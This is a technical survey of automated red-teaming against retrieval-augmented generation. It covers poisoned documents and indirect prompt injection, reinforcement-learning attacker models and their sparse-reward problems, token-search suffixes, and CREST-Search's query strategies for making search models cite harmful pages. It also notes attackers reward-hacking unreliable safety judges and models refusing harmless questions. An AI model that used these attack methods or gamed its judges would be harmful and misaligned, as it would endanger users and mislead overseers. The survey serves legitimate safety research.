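# Automated red-teaming of retrieval-augmented generation with trained attacker models

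## Retrieval-augmented generation and trained attacker models

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component fetches documents when a user asks a question, and a language model uses them to write its answer instead of relying only on what it learned in training. Red-teaming is deliberately attacking a system to find inputs that make it fail, which for a language model usually means harmful, false or private output. People wrote these attacks by hand at first and still do, but a second language model can be trained to generate them. Each attack this attacker model generates receives a score, and reinforcement learning adjusts the model to produce more of the kinds that scored well. Its successful attacks, mixed with harmless questions, can then be used to train the attacked system to be safer.

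Research on retrieval and research on trained attackers have developed somewhat separately. Many trained attackers have targeted only chat models without retrieval, or agents that read web pages and tool output. Their results apply to RAG only to the extent that the attacks would also get through the search step.

### One question through the pipeline

*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traces retrieval-augmented generation to Facebook's AI research team in 2020 and presents it as a remedy for hallucination (fluent but false answers) and outdated knowledge. Before anyone submits a question, the operator splits the documents into passages, and an embedding model converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Passage length is a compromise, since long passages obscure their main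 point and short ones lose their meaning.

A user might ask, "What are the clinical steps for evaluating chest pain?" This example, used throughout this section, comes from *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025). The embedding model also converts the question into a vector. The retriever scores every passage by how close its vector is to the question's, often using the cosine of the angle between them, and keeps the best few. In many systems, another model, called a reranker, then compares the question and passages more finely and reorders the passages. The system combines the passages, the question and a fixed instruction into one prompt, and the language model writes the answer. For chest pain, the passages might recommend triage and a risk assessment, then an ECG and a troponin test.

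Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, put the same thing in two lines:

R(q, D) = the k documents in D that score highest against q

y = F(q, R(q, D), P)

Here q is the query, D the document collection, P the instruction, F the language model and y the answer. A search agent repeats this process several times, writing its own search queries and reading the results before it answers. In both cases, the prompt combines the user's text with text from whoever wrote the documents, so an attacker can target the model through the documents as well as the query.

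### Where an attacker can act

The first attack route is the query. Anyone who can submit a question can submit an adversarial one. This requires only black-box access, in which the attacker sees the model's inputs and outputs but not its internals. The attacker may want to elicit a harmful answer or extract the document collection itself. Tran and colleagues describe queries that combine text chosen to retrieve private documents with a command to repeat whatever the retriever has found.

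To attack through the documents, an attacker must be able to place text where the retriever will look, such as on a public wiki page, but need not be able to read or delete anything already there. Tran and colleagues call this insert-only access. Mu and colleagues explain that a poisoned document must be close enough to the target question to rank among the top few results, and must then outweigh both the unpoisoned passages in the prompt and what the model learned in training. A poisoned passage on chest pain might state a false treatment as fact, or it might contain instructions addressed to the model, which would make it an indirect prompt injection.

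Some attacks assume more access. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the weights of the retriever or the language model, which is realistic when the operator uses an openly released model. Other attacks assume an intermediate level of access, where the attacker can also see, for example, the probability the model assigned to each token (a word or piece of a word).

Assumptions about the attacker's access determine how far an experiment's results apply to a real system. In *GPT-Red: Automated Red Teaming via Self-Play at Scale* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's attacker model GPT-Red may alter only a single tool response or a small set of unprivileged files, so it might replace one search result. But it is typically also given the user's latest message, can try its attack on the target a limited number of times, and has its text inserted at a fixed position in the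 target's input. A stranger editing a web page has none of these advantages and would first have to get the page retrieved.

### Attack success and over-refusal

A judge, which may be a person, a simple rule or another language model, labels each answer a success or a failure, and the attack success rate is the share of successes. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show that this definition leaves open what is being counted. Most published rates count goals, such as obtaining a certain set of instructions, rather than single attacks, and a study may count a goal as met if any one of many attempts succeeded. In a comparison by Huang and colleagues, one method had 392 tries per prompt and scored 89%, while its rival had a single try and scored 31%. With 392 tries, an attack that works one time in a hundred will succeed at least once with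 probability 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent harmful prompts to Llama 2 7B Chat fifty times each, using no attack technique but with the randomness of the output turned up, and 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once.

The judge's errors also distort measured attack success rates. Suppose half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. If its errors are mostly counting failed attacks as successes on one system and mostly missing successful ones on the other, the measured rates could be 60% and 46%. Small differences between attack success rates from different papers are therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

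Even with a perfect judge, attack success rate alone can't show whether a system is useful, because a system that refuses every question scores zero, the best possible result. A test therefore also needs to measure over-refusal by counting how many harmless queries the system refuses. The most useful queries for this are those that look harmful. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a routine programming question. Others present a harmless request in the form of an attack, for instance with a role-play preamble. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), an eight-billion-parameter model refused 17.5% of such prompts.

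A model's over-refusal rate does not reveal how often it complies with harmful prompts. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 openly available models, without retrieval, and found a correlation of −0.03 between the two. On one benchmark, Falcon-3-7B complied with no harmful prompts and refused 9.47% of benign ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B complied with 0.16% and refused 0.80%. A test made only of adversarial queries would rank Falcon first and would not show that it refused nearly twelve times as many benign prompts as Qwen. Airavata-7B refused 40.70% of benign prompts and still complied with 11.70% of harmful ones, so frequent refusal does not ensure safety either.

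Retrieval adds a cause of over-refusal that a chat model without retrieval does not have, because a harmless question can arrive with retrieved text that a safety-trained model has learned to reject. In the test set of Maskey and colleagues, a question about chest pain comes with sound passages on triage and ECGs and one offering a fake medical certification for euthanasia. Over the 263 benign test questions, some with clean documents and some with contaminated ones, Llama-3.1-8B refused 53.4% and Qwen1.5-7B refused 4.7%. Refusals by the Llama family rose with the number of harmful passages. The exact percentages are uncertain because the questions are machine-written and the judge is a language model, but such a wide gap between two models of similar size is unlikely to be noise. An attacker who can insert documents may therefore be able to make a service refuse certain questions without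 getting it to produce any harmful text.

### The training loop

*RedRFT* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) sets out a standard form for training an attacker by reinforcement learning. The version that follows refines it by having the attacker write several attacks for each goal.

1. The program draws a goal from a list, for instance making the target reveal private data, and puts it into the attacker's prompt.
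2. The attacker writes several different attacks for that goal, using random sampling so that they vary.
3. The target answers each attack. If the target is a RAG system, each attempt means running the retriever as well as the language model.
4. The judge scores each answer, and the score becomes the attack's reward. Further checks may lower it, for example a detector for gibberish.
5. The learning algorithm changes the attacker's weights so that attacks with high rewards become more probable, and the program returns to the first step.

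The target's weights stay fixed in this version, and the loop needs only the target's answers, so it works with black-box access. In co-training, the fifth step updates the defender too. Wallace and colleagues do this with GPT-Red, rewarding the defenders both for resisting the attack and for finishing the user's original task, so that they can't do well by simply refusing everything. They also give zero reward to any attack that breaks the rules of the scenario, because an attacker under training will otherwise find ways to cheat.

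The approach goes back to Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022). In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, they had one model write questions for a 280-billion-parameter chatbot without retrieval, while a classifier flagged offensive replies. Questions from a model that was only prompted drew offensive replies 3.7% of the time. Reinforcement learning raised the rate above 40%, but 78% of the questions then contained the word "invisible", for example asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible.

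Zheng and colleagues treat that collapse as a general weakness of the simplest version of the method: once a few patterns earn high rewards, the attacker repeats them and stops exploring. The attacker can therefore have a high success rate but very poor coverage, meaning it finds few distinct kinds of failure.

### GRPO and sparse reward

Many recent attackers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) for the fifth step. Older methods such as PPO train an extra model to predict how much reward to expect, and judge each output against that prediction. GRPO drops the extra model and compares the attacks written for the same goal with one another. The advantage of attack i, which sets how strongly training pushes towards or away from it, is

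Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Take four attacks, of which the first succeeds, so that the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25. The first attack lies 0.75 above it and the others 0.25 below. The standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.433. Dividing gives an advantage of about 1.73 for the successful attack and −0.58 for each of the three failures. Training then makes the token choices in the first attack more likely and those in the other three less likely. (The exact values depend on the convention for the standard deviation, as *OR Else* (2026) notes; dividing by three instead of four inside the formula gives 1.5 and −0.5, in the same proportion.)

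If all four attacks fail, the mean is zero, every difference is zero and so is the standard deviation. The advantage is then zero divided by zero, which standard implementations set to zero, according to *SCOPE-RL* (2026). *ExTra* (2026) proves that the part of the update driven by reward then vanishes. The only part that can remain is a separate penalty for straying from a reference model, if the designer has included one. The program therefore learns nothing about attacking from four runs of the target and four verdicts. It also learns nothing if all four attacks succeed. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the size of the learning signal for k successes among G attacks as √(k(G − k))/G, which is 0.43 for one success in four, 0.5 for two, and zero for none or all.

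This is the problem of sparse reward, and it bites hardest on the targets most worth testing. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, write down the chance that a group of K attacks contains at least one success and one failure. If each attack succeeds with probability s, that chance is

1 − (1 − s)ᴷ − sᴷ.

With four attacks per group, about 34% of groups provide a training signal for the attacker if one attack in ten succeeds, and about 4% do if one in a hundred succeeds. Larger groups help unless the success rate is zero. At one in a hundred, groups of 64 raise the share to 47%, but each group requires sixteen times as many runs of the target.

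Yin and colleagues encountered that last case. They trained a small attacker, Qwen3-4B, on AgentDyn, a benchmark of 560 injection cases in which the harmful text is placed directly in the material an agent reads, without passing through a retriever. Against GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra, the existing methods RL-Hammer and *PISmith* (2026) both had a final success rate of 0%, though they were designed to handle sparse reward. Yin and colleagues addressed this with a curriculum, training the attacker first against the weaker GPT-5-nano, then against Luna, then against Terra. After this training, 18.3% of its single attacks on Terra succeeded, and at least one of ten attacks succeeded in 45.0% of the test cases.

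The order of targets mattered a great deal. An attacker trained first on GPT-4o-mini and then on Luna succeeded against Luna at least once in ten tries in only 1.4% of cases, compared with 87.5% for one that started on GPT-5-nano. The important factor is whether the attacker already has some success against the next target when it starts training on it. Yin and colleagues propose measuring this before each stage, which takes far less compute than a failed training run. However, the zero success rates they report are specific to each pairing of attacker and target. A stronger starting model might have found a first success unaided, and GPT-Red began from strong reasoning models.

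Other remedies change the groups or the scores. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reviews methods that replace unanimous groups with fresh ones, or predict which groups will be unanimous and skip them. These methods save computation, but they cannot supply a successful attack if the attacker never produces one. Finer scores can help even then. *Learning to Inject* (2026) combines several measures into one reward, so when two failed attacks score differently, the better one still earns a higher advantage.

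### Prompted attackers and token search

Some automated attacks use a prompted attacker, an ordinary language model instructed to attack, rather than a trained one. It reads the target's reply, revises its attempt and tries again, with no change to its weights. The best-known methods are PAIR, which revises attempts through a conversation, and TAP, which branches the revisions into a tree and prunes the weak branches. *AutoPI* (2026) guides the search with a taxonomy of injection techniques. Prompted attackers need no compute-heavy preparation or stream of early successes, but they start afresh with every new goal. Training requires most of the compute up front, and some of what the attacker learns carries over. The attacker that Yin and colleagues trained against targets up to GPT-5.6-Terra also succeeded within ten tries in 47.3% of cases against GPT-6-Luna, which was not among its training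 targets.

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) gives an example of how an untrained attacker fails. Qwen2.5-14B, asked to attack, adds commentary that reveals its purpose, sets up a weak creative-writing scenario and then restates the forbidden request, which the target refuses. This is one chosen example, so it is weak evidence about prompted attackers in general, and stronger models do better. Still, a reward can train out a habit like revealing the attack's purpose. The starting model does not need to have its safeguards removed. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) began with an ordinary safety-trained model, and reinforcement learning improved its attacks even on kinds of goal absent from training.

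Gradient search over tokens uses no attacker model. A program uses the target's own weights to estimate which token change would move the target closer to the desired output, makes that change, and repeats, often for hundreds of steps. Reinforcement learning also computes gradients, but through the attacker, so it doesn't need the target's weights. Wallace and colleagues note that token search often requires white-box access, takes many queries and transfers poorly to new models. It also tends to produce unintelligible text, whereas Perez and colleagues wanted fluent questions because these represent failures that real users might encounter. In RAG, token search is still used to craft poisoned documents. As Tran and colleagues describe it, the white-box form of PoisonedRAG builds each poisoned passage from two segments, one optimized token by token to get the passage retrieved and one written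 to steer the answer.

The distinction between trained and prompted attackers has recently become less clear. GPT-Red is trained with reinforcement learning and learns, in part, how to search. Within a single attempt, it can send a draft to the target, study the result and edit the draft before submitting a final version. In a test with a prompted attacker, Wallace and colleagues found that repeatedly revising a draft worked better than making the same number of independent tries, and the advantage grew with the number of queries. Success rates for attackers of this kind mean little unless the query budget is also reported.

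## Harmful questions answered from harmless documents

Retrieval can lead a model to answer harmful questions that it would otherwise refuse, even when nobody has tampered with the documents. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) measured this effect in eleven models. The results matter for automated red-teaming because a model without retrieval refuses different questions from the RAG system built on it, so an attacker trained against the model alone is trained on a different pattern of refusals.

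### Eleven models with and without retrieval

An and colleagues put 5,592 harmful questions to each model, without disguising the questions or planting any documents. The questions came from nine existing test sets and covered sixteen kinds of risk, from malware to tailored financial advice. Without retrieval, the researchers instructed the model to use only its own knowledge. In the main RAG version, they included five passages from English Wikipedia in the prompt and instructed the model to use only those. They retrieved the passages from about 20 million using BM25, a standard method that ranks passages by the words they share with the query. They then used a model called Llama Guard 2 to classify each answer as safe or unsafe, taking the question into account.

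Eight of the eleven models were much less safe with retrieval. Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. It gave unsafe answers in seven of the sixteen risk categories without documents and in all sixteen with them. Letting it use its own knowledge as well as the passages made almost no difference.

An and colleagues tested whether Wikipedia supplied the harmful content and found that 94.7% of the sets of five passages were safe. They labelled a set unsafe if at least one passage contained a harmful answer to the question. Llama Guard 2 and Llama-3-70B both had to flag a passage, and the researchers then removed false alarms by hand. Most of the unsafe sets concerned malware, where an account of a famous historical program could help with a request for a new one. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers in each case.

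| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3 | 7.8 | 26.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.5 | 2.7 | 11.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8 | 6.9 | 34.6 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4 | 2.2 | 15.9 |
| Phi-3-Medium | 3.5 | 11.7 | 49.2 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 |
| Mistral-V0.2 | 8.7 | 19.9 | 60.3 |
| Mistral-V0.3 | 20.5 | 35.0 | 73.9 |
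| Zephyr-Beta | 38.5 | 36.7 | 76.9 |

Unsafe documents raise the risk sharply, but they are too rare to account for most of the increase. For Llama-3-8B, 94.7% of document sets were safe, and the model answered unsafely with 7.9% of them, which contributes about 7.5 percentage points to the overall rate of 9.2%. The other 5.3% of sets were unsafe, and the model answered unsafely with 31.5% of them, which contributes about 1.7 points. Roughly 82% of the model's unsafe answers therefore followed safe passages.

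Labelling errors are unlikely to explain the result. A passage counted as safe if either judge failed to flag it, so the labelling could have missed some unsafe passages. But for mislabelling to account for all of Llama-3-8B's extra unsafe answers, about a quarter of the sets labelled safe would have to be mislabelled, assuming those sets were as dangerous as the known unsafe ones.

### Why safe passages can lead to unsafe answers

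An and colleagues examined whether unsafe answers with retrieval came from the model's own safety, the documents or the model's skill at using documents. The model's own safety clearly matters, because the ranking of models by safety stayed much the same with retrieval, apart from Gemma-7B. Many of the questions that drew unsafe answers without documents also drew them with documents. The documents can't be the whole cause, because the same passages increased different risks in different models.

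In one example, Llama-3-8B without retrieval refused to write a guide to escaping the police in a high-speed chase. BM25 then found five harmless passages, most of them about car chases and one about Spitfire pilots escaping German fighters. With these in the prompt, the model wrote the guide. It was told to use only the passages, but most of its advice appeared in none of them. It did draw one suggestion from a passage, turning a description of the GPS trackers police use to follow cars into advice for the driver.

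An and colleagues suspect that safety training is too narrow. A model learns to refuse harmful questions that arrive on their own, but in RAG it has to summarise sources, a task that resembles little in its safety training. Once it has begun to answer, it also draws on information from its training. They did not test this explanation directly, but it fits their finding that even one passage can noticeably change a model's behaviour, and that further passages tend to make harmful answers more likely.

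They also tested whether models generally ignore the documents. They took 445 harmless factual questions whose answers appeared in the retrieved passages, then replaced those passages with random ones, so a model that relied entirely on its passages would get nothing right. Phi-3-Medium still answered 28.8% correctly from its own knowledge. Llama-3-8B answered only 0.3% correctly, yet it wrote most of the car-chase guide from memory. A general tendency to ignore documents therefore can't explain why Llama-3-8B became less safe.

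### Attack prompts meet the search step

An and colleagues next tested two token-search attacks, GCG and AutoDAN. Both add a suffix to a harmful question and tune it until the model is likely to begin its answer with a chosen compliant phrase. Unlike GCG, AutoDAN also favours readable text. The attacker could use the retriever but not change the documents. For each of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-V0.3, the researchers randomly chose 50 questions that the model refused both with and without retrieval. They ran each method five times per question, for 250 attempts.

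Prompts tuned on Llama-3-8B without retrieval had a high success rate in that setting, but most failed when the same model received retrieved passages, regardless of how many. Mistral-V0.3 also had a drop in success rate, but a smaller one. AutoDAN's prompts transferred slightly better than GCG's.

One reason for the loss is that the suffix was tuned for a particular short input, and a RAG prompt usually adds thousands of tokens of other text. Documents also change how a compliant answer begins. The most effective target phrase for Llama-3-8B without documents began "Here is", but its answers with documents typically began "Based on the provided documents, I will". A suffix tuned to produce the first opening probably has less influence when the model is about to write the second, although An and colleagues did not test this separately.

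The suffix also changes the search. In the notation used earlier, let q be the harmful question and s the suffix. An attacker who retrieves passages for the plain question and then tunes the suffix against them is attacking

F(q + s, R(q, D), P).

When the attacker submits the finished prompt, the retriever searches with the suffix included, so the system computes

F(q + s, R(q + s, D), P).

When the system searches with the full attack prompt, the model may see passages that the attacker never tuned against. An and colleagues measured the effect by tuning new prompts with five fixed passages retrieved for the plain question. These prompts worked well with the fixed passages but less well when the system searched with the full prompt. They still beat the prompts tuned without documents, and they worked best when the number of passages was the same in tuning and testing.

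An attacker aimed at a RAG system should therefore train against the whole pipeline, retrieving passages again for every attempt. This is difficult with token search, because, as An and colleagues note, retrieving after every step would be slow and the search might never settle on a good suffix. They suggest penalising changes that alter the retrieved passages, or tuning one suffix against many different sets of passages. It is easier with an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning, because the training loop can run the retriever on every attempt.

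An attacker trained without retrieval would also waste effort disguising questions that the RAG system answers when asked plainly. The suffix test does not show this, because it used only questions that the model refused both with and without retrieval. For the same reason, the suffixes' failure does not show that RAG is safer overall. The test also covered only two fairly small models and no attacker trained by reinforcement learning. Fluent attacks that stay close to the original topic might survive the search step better, but AutoDAN's small advantage is only weak evidence of this.

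### Harmful answers and harmful topics

With a live retriever, An and colleagues could not control how closely each passage matched the question or how much of the answer it contained. In September 2026, a new benchmark separated these factors. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, left out the retriever and supplied the documents themselves. Each harmful question appears in four conditions:

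- **No documents:** the model uses only its own knowledge.
- **Oracle:** the prompt includes a Wikipedia article that contains the answer.
- **On-topic:** the articles concern the same subject but do not contain the answer.
- **Random:** the articles are harmless and unrelated, for example one on climate change and birds.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the questions from Wikipedia articles. Of the 987 questions, 304 concern explosives, so the researchers tested a more balanced set of 346, with at most 20 for each of 20 kinds of harm. GPT-4.1-mini checked the documents and found a full answer in 200 of the oracle articles, a partial one in the other 146, and none in the on-topic articles. Five openly available models answered every question in every condition, producing 6,920 answers.

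Indira Saravanan and Fraser measured accuracy separately from harmfulness. They counted an answer to a harmful question as accurate if it gave the specific information requested, regardless of any warnings. The table shows the percentage of accurate answers. Its first column comes from a separate test using harmless questions whose answers were in the documents.

| Model | Harmless, oracle | Harmful, no documents | Harmful, oracle | Harmful, on-topic | Harmful, random |
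|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-14B | 91.9 | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90.1 | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.8 | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 84.4 | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4 | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

The correlation between the two oracle columns was −0.70, although Indira Saravanan and Fraser had expected the models that used documents best to give the most accurate harmful answers. Five models are too few to establish a general rule, but Phi-4 shows that a model can use documents well and still withhold much of what they contain.

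An answer counted as unsafe if at least two of three other models flagged it as harmful. All five models were least safe in the oracle condition and safest with random documents. With on-topic documents, Gemma, Llama and Ministral were about as safe as without documents, or safer. Phi-4 was slightly less safe, though its rate of unsafe answers remained very low, and only Qwen was clearly less safe. In one answer, Qwen stated that the documents lacked the details needed to disperse a chemical agent, then listed steps from its own knowledge.

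These results confirm that testing without retrieval is not enough. Qwen was the third safest model without documents but the least safe with oracle or on-topic ones. An and colleagues concluded that the safest model without retrieval would probably also be the safest with it. That was true here, as Phi-4 was the safest in both settings and Llama was second in both. But harmless documents on a dangerous topic had a much less consistent effect than in their study.

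The type of question may explain part of the difference. An and colleagues included requests to write a guide or a speech, which a model can complete from memory. RAG-Safety-Bench leaves out requests to generate harmful content and has questions about particular facts instead. If the supplied articles lack the fact, a model would naturally respond that the documents do not contain it.

In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) had models fetch a chosen web page and answer a harmful request based on it. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Even pages that argued against the harmful act raised the average score across eight models from 1.80 to 2.25, while off-topic pages had no such effect. Masking words specific to the harmful subject made the models refuse again. These results support the idea that a relevant page prompts a model to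 use harmful knowledge it already has.

Three of their models also appear in RAG-Safety-Bench, and the two studies broadly agree on them. With pages opposing the harm, Qwen-2.5-7B's score rose from 1.97 to 2.90, while Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B showed no reliable increase. The Llama result is less certain because nearly half of that model's outputs contained only a command to fetch the page. Still, the agreement suggests that the effect of harmless on-topic text depends heavily on the model.

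In the random condition, unrelated articles made all five models in RAG-Safety-Bench safer. This counts against the proposal in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) that retrieving any text at all weakens the safety of search agents. The random condition is a weaker test of whether length alone weakens safety, because the random articles can be much shorter than the on-topic ones. In the one full example that Indira Saravanan and Fraser print, the random articles total 8,261 characters and the on-topic articles 33,864.

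### Refusing and failing to find the answer

The random condition also looks safe because a model that must answer from irrelevant documents, such as articles about birds, may decline for lack of information rather than because of its safety training. Indira Saravanan and Fraser therefore used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to separate these refusals from safety refusals. Refusals for lack of information generally became more common with on-topic documents and more common still with random ones.

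Phi-4 gave both kinds of refusal to a question about a method for causing fatal car crashes. Without documents, it refused, citing harm. With articles about gardening, it replied that they did not mention the subject. Counting both answers as refusals makes them look equally safe, but the second gives no reason to expect a refusal if the retriever finds a document that covers the subject. Human annotators agreed with the sorting of answers about 85% of the time. Most disagreements involved answers in which the model claimed to lack information and then gave some.

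The same distinction explains Gemma-7B's apparent safety in the study by An and colleagues. It refused 22.2% of the harmless factual questions even though its passages contained the answers, while no other model refused more than 4.7%. It often could not find information, harmful or not. Claude-3.5-Sonnet had the highest accuracy on the harmless questions, 77.8%, and also a very low rate of unsafe answers, so inability does not explain its safety.

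An attacker model normally receives zero reward whether the target refuses the request or finds nothing useful in the retrieved passages. The attacker needs to rephrase the request in the first case and use words that retrieve other passages in the second. Supplying an oracle document during testing helps to distinguish the two failures, because a model that can use documents then has the information it needs.

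### Judges that disagree

Whether an attack earns a reward also depends on which judge scores it. Indira Saravanan and Fraser compared the three judges in RAG-Safety-Bench (LlamaGuard-3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard) using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.66 between LlamaGuard and WildGuard, and 0.47 and 0.48 between ShieldGemma and the other two. The judges flagged similar shares of answers as unsafe overall (14%, 17% and 20%), but differed widely on some subjects. On fraud, LlamaGuard flagged 14.8% of answers, WildGuard 16.2% and ShieldGemma 0.2%. ShieldGemma's four policies cover dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual content, and none is specifically about fraud. On chemical weapons, ShieldGemma flagged 33.0% of answers, about twice as many as LlamaGuard.

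Such a gap could determine which failures an attacker learns to find during training. Suppose the fraud figures were the attacker's chances of success. GRPO gets a training signal only from groups that contain both a success and a failure. With groups of four attacks, about 51% of groups would meet that condition under WildGuard, compared with fewer than 1% under ShieldGemma. An attacker trained with ShieldGemma would therefore learn almost nothing about fraud, and its results would make the target look safe in that area.

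The judges also missed some answers that provided the requested information. In one case, Ministral explained techniques for spreading misinformation and described the explanation as educational. A benchmark can still be useful despite such errors, and Indira Saravanan and Fraser found similar broad trends with all their judges. Such errors are a bigger problem in training, where each verdict changes the attacker and a consistent error repeatedly pushes it in the same wrong direction.

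Retrieved documents can make the judge less reliable, as well as the target. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five safety judges on the same material with and without harmless Wikipedia passages. For harmful questions, adding the passages changed 10.9% of verdicts on the question and 8.4% of verdicts on the answer. Of the changed verdicts on questions, 72% went from right to wrong. The researchers checked 150 of the changed verdicts on answers by hand and found that 64% had become wrong. For harmless questions, most changed verdicts on the question were corrections, which suggests that encyclopedic text pushes judges towards "safe". A judge that reads the whole RAG prompt could therefore miss a successful attack. An and colleagues avoided this problem by showing their judge only the question and the answer.

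Judges can also reward attacks that failed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with 6,642 human labels on answers from attacked models without retrieval. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. The sample contained only answers that another judge had marked harmful, so it probably exaggerates the error rate on ordinary answers. But training an attacker also selects for answers that a judge will mark harmful. Much of the apparent success of Best-of-N, an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts per question, came from false positives.

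Using several judges or scoring rules may reduce reward hacking, in which attacks exploit the scoring instead of the target. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* reports no significant reward hacking when the judge's rules varied with the goal, but more in early trials with a single goal and a single detector. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) describes another precaution, measuring the finished attacker with a different judge from the one used to train it.

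## Attackers that write queries for models with search

An attacker can learn how a search step affects its queries only if the search runs on every attempt. In *When Search Goes Wrong*, Ou, Chen and colleagues (2026) built an attacker that works this way, called CREST-Search. It writes queries that look harmless but lead commercial models with live web search to cite unsafe pages. They trained its query-writing model by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, rather than by reinforcement learning.

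### Harmless answers with harmful links

Unlike a chat model, a model with web search can fail by giving a careful answer that links to a harmful page. Ou and colleagues call this "citation risk", and a judge that reads only the answer would miss it. They use "response risk" for a harmful answer and "combined risk" for a harmful answer that also cites a harmful page. The attacker in this setting has only black-box access and plants no pages, so it relies on harmful material already on the web.

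CREST-Search uses three strategies:

- **Keyword injection** adds words that often appear on harmful sites to an otherwise ordinary query, so that the search engine ranks those sites higher.
- **Exaggeration** pushes a claim beyond what is reasonable, so that fringe pages match the query better than reliable ones.
- **Role play** gives the model a profession or scenario that makes the search seem legitimate.

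Keyword injection and exaggeration act mainly on the search results, while role play acts mainly on the model's willingness to fetch and cite them. Ou and colleagues combine each strategy with five kinds of harmful content (harassment, hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence), which gives fifteen scenarios. For each scenario, the system runs a refinement loop:

1. The query-writing model receives the strategy and the kind of content, and generates several different queries.
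2. The target searches the web and answers each query. Automated moderation tools then check both the answer and the pages it cites.
3. If no cited page is harmful, a judgment model reads the query and the moderation results and writes advice on how to revise the query.
4. The query-writing model revises the query, and the loop repeats until the target cites a harmful page or the rounds run out.

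The judgment model uses the moderation results on the answer to help tell failures apart, so the written advice can reflect why a query failed, unlike a reward of zero. The loop does not change the query-writing model's weights, so nothing learned from one query carries over to the next. Ou and colleagues therefore turned the successful queries into a training set, WebSearch-Harm.

### Building WebSearch-Harm

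Ou and colleagues built the dataset in four stages.

1. **Seed queries.** Experts wrote a small set of queries by hand. The researchers ran these through the refinement loop, kept the ones that worked, and used them as examples from which a model generated a much larger pool.
2. **Refinement.** The larger pool went through the loop as well, with at most ten rounds per query.
3. **Cleaning.** The researchers removed duplicates and queries that never led the target to harmful content.
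4. **Checking the balance.** They counted queries by strategy and kind of content, and added more where there were too few.

GPT-4o-mini wrote the queries, GPT-4o-search-preview was the target and GPT-4o gave the advice. The final dataset has 1,431 queries, of which 556 use role play, 514 keyword injection and 361 exaggeration. The balancing only partly succeeded, since the fifteen scenarios have between 53 and 127 queries each.

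Each training example pairs a query that worked with an instruction naming a strategy and a kind of content. Ou and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini-2.5-Flash on these pairs. They chose it over GPT-4o mainly because, by their account, OpenAI prohibits fine-tuning on harmful data while Google permits it in a controlled form for security research.

Selecting successful queries partly serves as a reward, but it happens only once. Unlike GRPO, this method discards failed queries and does not train the query-writing model on its own later attempts. Its advantage is that training does not depend on the untrained model succeeding by chance, because the expert examples and up to ten rounds of advice supply the first successes.

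### Results on four commercial models

Ou and colleagues tested GPT-4o-search-preview, GPT-4o-mini-search-preview, Gemini-2.0-flash-search and Gemini-2.5-flash-search. They generated 100 queries for each of the fifteen scenarios and ran every query three times. They counted an attempt as successful if either of two moderation models flagged the answer or a cited page. They compared CREST-Search with four earlier sources of attacks: UAT, a token-search method; RED-EVAL, which stages a conversation; DangerousQA; and HarmBench, a framework for generating tests of harmful behaviour.

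| Source of queries | Self-BLEU | Queries flagged as toxic (%) | Risk detected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREST-Search | 0.59 | 23.6 | 80.5 |
| HarmBench | 0.48 | 53.8 | 11.6 |
| DangerousQA | 0.61 | 65.5 | 10.5 |
| RED-EVAL | 0.76 | 49.9 | 5.7 |
| UAT | 0.77 | 87.9 | 5.2 |

Self-BLEU measures how much the queries overlap in wording, so a lower score means more variety. The three strategies worked about equally well, with success rates between 78.9% and 81.6%. The attacks also transferred between different companies' models. Every training query came from attacks on an OpenAI model, yet the Gemini models showed more failures on average than the GPT models. Ou and colleagues suggest that Google's stronger search engine finds more of the harmful pages.

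Much of CREST-Search's lead over the earlier methods comes from counting harmful citations as failures. In 74.7% of the failures it found, a cited page was harmful but the answer was not. The answer itself was harmful in the remaining quarter or so, which is roughly 20% of all queries. If only harmful answers counted, CREST-Search's success rate might be less than twice HarmBench's, instead of seven times as high. The earlier methods were not designed to produce harmful citations, so their low scores show that they miss this kind of failure, not that they are weak attacks in general.

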